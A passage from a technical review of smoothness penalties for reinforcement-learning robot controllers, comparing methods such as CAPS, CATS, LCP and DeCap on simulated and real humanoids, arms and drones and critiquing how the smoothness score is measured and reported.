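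The backflip also shows a limitation of penalising the slope. The body's state changes quickly during a flip, so commands can change quickly even when the slope is gentle. An action-rate penalty acts on those changes directly.

LCP probably did poorly because its weight was too low. As Xie and colleagues write it, LCP penalises ‖Jᵀ(a − μ)‖², where a − μ is the exploration noise. Their noise had a variance of 0.01 in each component, so this penalty averages a hundredth of the sum of the squared entries of J. They still gave both penalties a weight of 10, which made LCP about a hundred times weaker than the other on average.

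With an ordinary network, training with the Jacobian penalty needed almost twice as many iterations as the other methods, and each iteration took about 1.5 times as long. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this extra training time with a network that takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a matrix, which multiplies the body's state. This matrix is the Jacobian, so penalising it takes little extra computation.

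The experiment also shows that jitter was not helping the humanoid follow the recordings of walking and footwork. The largest weight on the reward's smoothness penalty slowed learning of these motions but eventually gave better imitation, even though the imitation score excludes that penalty.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared the two placements on walking, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and three random seeds per method. One reward penalised only the first difference of the action, and another penalised the first and second differences. The other methods were LCP, CaT and the paper's own method, DeCap. The action rate is in radians per second, and the last column is the return for following the commanded velocity.

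| Method | Action rate, upper body | Action rate, lower body | Tracking return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, first difference | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.0 |
| Reward, first and second differences | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.0 |
| LCP | 1.76 | 8.75 | 30.7 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 6.70 | 34.2 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.0 |

The reward with both differences produced motion as smooth as LCP's in the upper body and 32% smoother in the lower body, and it kept more of the tracking return. However, LCP's average velocity error was slightly smaller, at 0.28 against 0.30 metres per second. Panchal and colleagues adapted both methods from earlier work and do not report tuning them equally.

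DeCap was the smoothest controller. It limits the upper and lower body separately, for example to action rates of 5 and 20 radians per second respectively. Like CaT, it enforces these limits by making the controller risk losing later reward, but the risk begins at 70% of the limit. DeCap therefore learned smoothness through its return, as it would with a reward penalty, rather than through a term in the policy's objective. Its advantage in the upper body may come mainly from the separate limits. A reward could also penalise the arms more heavily than the legs, but the study did not test this.

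Panchal and colleagues then ran three of the controllers on a real G1. The one with both reward penalties walked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. On identical walks, its upper-body action rate was 0.25, compared with 0.10 for DeCap, and the lower-body rates were nearly equal. The robot's torso sometimes jerked on gravel under this controller, and an operator had to intervene to keep the robot stable when it carried an unfamiliar 1.2-kilogram load. DeCap needed no intervention. Panchal and colleagues did not run LCP on the robot, so the hardware test compares methods that act through the return with each other, but not with regularising the policy directly.

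None of these experiments tunes reward and policy penalties equally on a real machine. Ahn and colleagues left reward penalties out of their robot-arm tests to see what each policy penalty did by itself, so those tests do not compare the two. A fair test would use one task reward and one algorithm, try the same number of weights for both kinds of penalty, and let the policy observe its past actions. It would then compare the original task return at equal smoothness.

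## What smoothing costs, and how it is measured

Smoothing can lower a controller's return, slow its response and lengthen its training. Published estimates of these effects vary widely, partly because tasks and training set-ups differ, and partly because researchers tune their methods and average their results differently.

### An average that leaves out two tasks

In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann and colleagues trained PPO on eight simulated tasks, with nine random seeds each, without smoothing and with seven smoothing methods. Four of the tasks were standard test problems. In the others, a robot hand turned a cube, and a four-legged robot imitated recorded movement, followed velocity commands or stood on its hind legs. The method they judge best in simulation combines LipsNet with the L2C2 penalty. They report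 that it made control 26.8% smoother on average and reduced performance by at most 2.8%.

The average leaves out Ant and a spacecraft-landing task because results on these varied widely between methods. The combined method's return fell from 170 to −281 on the landing task and rose from 833 to 1,684 on Ant. Among the six remaining tasks, the largest loss in the published table is 3.6%, on a reaching task, which is within the spread between seeds. The average improvement in smoothness over all eight tasks would be about 38%, but that would include the landing task, where the method failed.

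Christmann and colleagues suspect that the landing policy got stuck early in training, optimising smoothness instead of the task. The training set-up also affects how much return is lost. When Christmann and colleagues tested CAPS alone, with weights from the original paper, PPO's return on this task fell from 170 to −117, whereas Mysore and colleagues had seen it fall only from 169 to 141.

On the real four-legged robot, varying the simulator's physics during training already made control smoother, so the smoothing methods had less to improve. All of them helped when the robot followed velocity commands, but several made control rougher on the other two tasks. L2C2 and the combined method did best. When someone lifted the robot off the ground or flipped it over, ordinary policies tended to produce sudden bursts of high-frequency commands, while the combined method's policy stopped moving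 the robot until it was upright on the ground again.

### Two later benchmarks

Kwak and Hwang tested ASAP on six simulated tasks. The smoothness score fell by 43.3% on average with PPO and by 27.9% with SAC. The loss of return was usually small. On Hopper with PPO, for example, the score fell by 89.5% and the return by 7%.

They also trained PPO on four tasks in a more detailed robot simulator, with randomised physics and noisy observations. When a simulated Franka arm had to reach a target and stay there, smoothing reduced its average distance from the target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, smoothing hardly changed the average return but doubled the spread, so reporting only the average would miss this effect. Kwak and Hwang attribute the wider spread to some training runs failing to learn the task properly because the penalty limited exploration.

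Kwak and Hwang also co-wrote the CATS paper with Ahn and colleagues. They tested CATS on five tasks with both PPO and SAC, trained each combination of task and algorithm ten times, and scored each trained policy on ten held-out seeds. CATS reduced the smoothness score by 63.2% on average.

The effect on return is uncertain for any single task. With SAC on Ant, for example, the return rose from 3,656 to 4,251, but combining the two published confidence intervals gives a 95% range for the true change of roughly −230 to +1,420, or from a 6% loss to a 39% gain. The stronger evidence for CATS is that average return rose in all ten combinations.

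Other methods beat CATS on one of the two measures in five combinations. Each cell gives the return and then the smoothness score.

| Task and algorithm | CATS | Other method | What the other method did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing, PPO | 227 / 0.194 | LipsNet++: 135 / 0.144 | smoothness |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,002 / 0.222 | Grad-CAPS: 3,309 / 0.578 | return |
| Pendulum, PPO | −183.9 / 0.343 | CAPS: −175.2 / 0.421 | return |
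| Ant, SAC | 4,251 / 0.557 | LipsNet++: 4,283 / 2.264 | return |
| Pendulum, SAC | −149.0 / 0.291 | ASAP: −148.1 / 0.485 | return |

No method beat CATS on both measures at once, but the methods were not tuned equally. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ with equal budgets, choosing the smoothest setting whose return stayed within the uncertainty of the unsmoothed baseline. For CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP, they used settings from the ASAP study, which were not chosen by this rule. Some of these four methods might have been smoother with larger weights.

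Ahn and colleagues also point out that CATS was the only method that never reduced the average return on the three walking robots, Ant, Hopper and Walker. ASAP reduced it only with SAC on Ant, where the return was 3,588 against 3,656 for the baseline. Both confidence intervals are more than ten times as wide as this gap.

CATS's 19.8% training overhead was measured in four PPO runs on Walker, using one type of graphics card. The percentage would probably be smaller with a slower simulator, because the penalty adds computation only to the policy updates.

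### Phasing in the penalty

Part of CATS's advantage comes from its gradually rising penalty weight, which Ahn and colleagues compared with two constant weights. Each cell again gives the return and the smoothness score.

| Weight of the temporal penalty | Ant, SAC | Walker, PPO | Ant, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 / 2.286 | 3,510 / 1.682 | 1,411 / 1.464 |
| Half, throughout | 3,129 / 0.532 | 3,777 / 0.459 | 3,024 / 0.163 |
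| Full, throughout | 2,572 / 0.290 | 3,188 / 0.342 | 2,973 / 0.124 |
| Rising from zero to full | 4,251 / 0.557 | 4,071 / 0.407 | 2,973 / 0.127 |

The rising weight gave a higher return than both constant weights in five of the six combinations of algorithm and task, the exception being PPO on Ant. With SAC on Ant, applying the full weight from the start reduced the return by 30%, so using a temporal penalty does not by itself keep the loss of return small. The result also supports Christmann and colleagues' suspicion that a policy can become smooth too early in training.

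The main comparison mixes two differences, because CATS has both a rising weight and a purely temporal penalty. Ahn and colleagues avoided this in a narrower test on Hopper and Walker. They trained PPO and SAC with the temporal term of CAPS alone, with its spatial term alone, and with LipsNet++. They raised each method's weight to reach smoothness scores of about 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and compared returns at each level. Returns were similar with moderate smoothing, but the temporal term kept substantially more of the return when smoothing was strong. This is the best evidence that spatial smoothing reduces return more than temporal smoothing does, although it covers only two simulated robots and noise-free observations.

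### Whether a spatial penalty is needed

The Boston drone results suggest that a temporal penalty alone is not enough, since agents trained with only that term were smooth in simulation but rough in flight. Ahn and colleagues, however, conclude that a temporal penalty was enough for both kinds of smoothness on their tasks.

To test this, they added random errors to the observations of trained policies. At a noise level of 0.3, each error is at most 0.3 times that observation's standard deviation under the unsmoothed policy. The table gives the return and smoothness score for PPO on Walker.

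| Noise level | No smoothing | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,510 / 1.682 | 3,626 / 0.505 | 4,071 / 0.407 |
| 0.2 | 3,301 / 2.227 | 3,831 / 0.706 | 3,588 / 0.690 |
| 0.3 | 2,851 / 2.379 | 3,327 / 0.809 | 3,384 / 0.870 |
| 0.5 | 1,652 / 2.307 | 2,398 / 0.961 | 2,427 / 1.116 |

On both Walker and Hopper, CATS was smoother than the unsmoothed policy and earned more reward at every noise level. But on Walker with PPO, CAPS was smoother than CATS once the noise reached 0.3. CATS's smoothness advantage over the unsmoothed policy also shrank as noise increased. With SAC on Hopper, its smoothness score (lower is smoother) was 83% below the unsmoothed policy's at zero noise and 43% below it at a noise level of 0.5. One would expect this decline from a penalty that acts mainly along the machine's direction of motion.

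Ahn and colleagues also measured the spatial effect that their proposition predicts. From 10,000 episodes per policy, they picked out groups of transitions that led to nearly the same next state and compared the policy's actions in the states just before. On Hopper with PPO, the average squared difference between these actions fell from 0.384 to 0.006. They did not scale the differences by the overall size of the actions, so a policy that took smaller actions would also score lower.

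Finally, they trained PPO policies for a real Franka arm, without domain randomisation or smoothness penalties in the reward. In one task, the arm had to hold its gripper within 5 or 10 centimetres of a target for a second.

| Controller | Success in simulation, 5 cm / 10 cm | Success on the real arm, 5 cm / 10 cm | Smoothness score, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88.5% / 100% | 1 / 3 of 36 | 4.345 / 6.104 |
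| CAPS | 99.9% / 100% | 0 / 18 of 36 | 0.106 / 0.081 |
| CATS | 100% / 100% | 6 / 26 of 36 | 0.106 / 0.105 |

CATS was as smooth on the real arm as in simulation, so a temporal penalty can transfer. Accuracy transferred much less well. CATS succeeded in every simulated trial at 5 centimetres but in only six of 36 real ones, and CAPS, which was slightly smoother on the real arm, succeeded in none. In a second task, placing a cube, PPO succeeded in four of ten trials, CATS in five and CAPS in six, but ten trials are too few to rank them.

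The drone and the arm differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The drone's propellers shake the frame that carries its rotation sensors, so rough commands can add noise to the sensor readings. The arm is heavier, and Ahn and colleagues scaled down its position commands and used compliant low-level control for safety, both of which reduce shaking. If this made the arm's observations less noisy, it needed spatial smoothness less.

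Tuning could explain the rest. The drone study reports one version with only the temporal term, and that version's penalty did not rise during training. Kwak and Hwang likewise found that adding ASAP's spatial term to the temporal term of CAPS reduced PPO's score from 0.371 to 0.235 on Hopper and from 0.872 to 0.389 on Walker. But they kept the temporal weight fixed, so the combined version had a larger total penalty. CATS later reached 0.222 and 0.407 on the same two tasks with a temporal term alone. The training set-ups differed somewhat, but the similar scores suggest that a heavier temporal penalty can provide much of the smoothing that a spatial one does when observations are clean. Settling whether this also holds for noisy machines would require flying the drone with a controller trained under a heavier, gradually increasing temporal penalty.

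### Slow oscillation that penalties leave behind

Any smoothness penalty that still lets the machine move leaves some oscillation. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues (2025) trained networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do, to control the joint torques of a simulated Franka arm. One network learned to predict the arm's motion, and the policy then learned by following the gradient of the predicted distance to the target. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning.

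The trained arm often overshot and oscillated near its target. Huebotter and colleagues added penalties on the squared command and on the squared change between commands, with three weights for each, and switched them on only after a warm-up phase. The penalties made the commands smoother and the arm slower, but they also slowed learning and slightly reduced performance. The oscillation disappeared completely only when the penalties were heavy enough to stop the arm from moving.

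Huebotter and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the training objective, which does not require the arm to come to rest. The squared distance to the target also changes little near the target, so small swings are barely penalised. Ordinary recurrent networks oscillated in the same way, so the pulses were not the cause.

The arm's inputs may have contributed. The paper lists joint angles and positions but no velocities. If a torque is proportional to the distance from the target, the arm behaves like a mass on a spring:

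x″ = −k·x

Without friction, the arm swings forever at a frequency proportional to √k. An action penalty lowers k, which slows the swing but does not damp it. The swing ends only at k = 0, when the arm no longer moves. Damping requires a torque that opposes the velocity. The networks keep some memory of past inputs and could estimate velocity from it, so this can be only part of the explanation.

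*Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in humanoid controllers trained to imitate recorded human motion. After the team moved the smoothness penalties from the reward to the policy, the humanoid still swayed slowly in some clips, and heavier weights on CAPS or Grad-CAPS did not remove the sway. A slow sway incurs little penalty because the command changes little from one step to the next. In a 50 Hz loop, a sway of amplitude 1 at half a cycle per second has an average squared change of 0.002 per step. A command that flips between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step has a tenth of the amplitude, but its average squared change is 0.04, so it incurs 20 times the penalty.

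### How the smoothness score depends on the recording

Nearly all the comparisons above use the smoothness score of Mysore and colleagues. Christmann and colleagues describe it as independent of the control frequency, but by its formula the score does depend on that frequency. The scores below, multiplied by 1,000, are for two ten-second commands, one a deliberate 5 Hz movement of amplitude 1 and the other a 40 Hz flicker of amplitude 0.1.

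| Recording | 5 Hz, amplitude 1 | 40 Hz, amplitude 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 100 Hz | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sampled at 100 Hz for 20 seconds | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Sampled at 100 Hz, amplitudes doubled | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Doubling the sampling rate doubles both f_s and the number of components n, so the score of an unchanged movement falls to a quarter. A longer recording also increases n. The score is proportional to amplitude, so a steering command in degrees scores 57 times as high as the same command in radians.

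The calculation assumes the software divides the Fourier amplitudes by the number of samples. Without that division, recording length doesn't affect the scores of these two signals, and doubling the sampling rate halves them. The formulas printed in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) omit the division, so even two studies of the same task may use different scales.

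Differences in training also affect comparisons between papers. For unsmoothed PPO on the pendulum task, Christmann and colleagues report a score of 0.77, Kwak and Hwang 0.38, and Ahn and colleagues 0.47. For unsmoothed SAC on Hopper, Kwak and Hwang report 0.86 and Ahn and colleagues 1.51, a larger percentage difference than any improvement ASAP made with SAC. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

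### What the score misses

The two signals also rank differently on other measures of roughness. The table treats them as continuous.

| Measure | 5 Hz, amplitude 1 | 40 Hz, amplitude 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the command travels per second | 20 | 16 |
| Reversals per second | 10 | 80 |
| Average squared command | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Jerk, relative to the 5 Hz signal | 1 | 51 |

If the command sets a motor's current, the slow signal produces 100 times as much heat in the windings. If gears wear a little at every reversal, the flicker may be worse. Jerk grows with the cube of the frequency, so by that measure the flicker is 51 times as rough. The two signals have similar smoothness scores because, for a single frequency, the score depends only on frequency times amplitude, as does the distance travelled.

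Studies that report several measures find similar disagreements between them. The flight-control study reports both the smoothness score and the average change in command per step, and found the score more sensitive to small high-frequency components, which barely affect the average change. *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (2026) reports the average change in command and motor jerk, which reflects the machine's response as well as the policy.

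Jiang and colleagues trained their humanoid controller in four ways and compared the results on motions that were not in the training data. The fourth column shows how much of the command's variation between 0.5 and 25 Hz lies above 8 Hz.

| Smoothing | Success on the harder test set | Action rate | Share above 8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 91.8% | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| None | 95.3% | 1.46 | 6.3% |
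| CAPS | 93.3% | 0.85 | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAPS | 93.4% | 0.56 | 0.7% |

Smoothing reduced success in every case, but Grad-CAPS matched the smoothness of the reward penalties with about half the loss. The reward penalties also covered effort, which may explain some of their extra loss, and the study does not show how either placement performs at other weights. CAPS looks almost as smooth as the reward penalties when measured by its share of high frequencies, but its action rate is 55% higher. The share is a ratio, so a controller can lower it by adding slow movement without removing any flicker.

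An average over an episode can also hide a short burst of shaking. If a controller is still for nine seconds and shakes for one, its average change per step is a tenth of what it is during the shaking. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) therefore measures the spread of commands within a short sliding window, which would catch the bursts that Christmann and colleagues saw when they lifted their robot.

None of these measures can replace hardware readings. In the drone flights, the PID controller had almost the same smoothness score as the agents trained with only a spatial penalty, but drew nearly twice the current. The agents trained with only a temporal penalty scored almost three times as high as the PID controller, yet drew slightly less current. Current depends on how hard the motors push as well as how often the command changes. In Yang and colleagues' simulated office, smoother control coincided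 with higher energy use.

A controller can also get a low score while failing at its task. In the benchmark by Christmann and colleagues, the smoothest controller for the robot hand scored 0.09, against 1.82 for ordinary PPO, but its return was 166 instead of 5,025. Checking the return reveals this kind of failure only if the reward reflects the task, and the reward for the automated car that parked on the ramp did not.

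### What a fair comparison reports

The selection rule that Ahn and colleagues used for CATS and LipsNet++ would be a good standard if researchers applied it to every method and tried the same number of settings for each. Final results should then come from new training runs, because the best of many settings usually scores highest partly by luck.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of test episodes, because a thousand episodes from one policy measure that policy precisely but do not show whether the next training run would do as well. The figures after the ± sign also need a label, because Christmann and colleagues report standard deviations and Ahn and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals. With ten runs, the confidence interval extends about 0.7 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the same spread looks smaller when reported as a confidence interval.

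Every penalty has a weight that trades return for smoothness, so a result at one weight is weak evidence about the method. Depending on the weight, a constant penalty on SAC in Ant lowers the score by 77% with a 14% loss of return, or by 87% with a 30% loss. Plotting return against smoothness at several weights per method shows which method loses less return at the smoothness a machine needs. Researchers should also state the control rate, recording length and command units behind each score.

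Such curves should cover several levels of sensor noise and delay, ideally measured on the machine, because the ranking of CAPS and CATS on Walker changed with noise. On hardware, the useful measurements are motor current, temperature and tracking error, taken from several independently trained policies per method. Ahn and colleagues tested only the policy from each method that performed best in simulation on the arm, so their trials compare three individual policies. The drone flights are stronger in this respect because they used ten agents for each version of CAPS.
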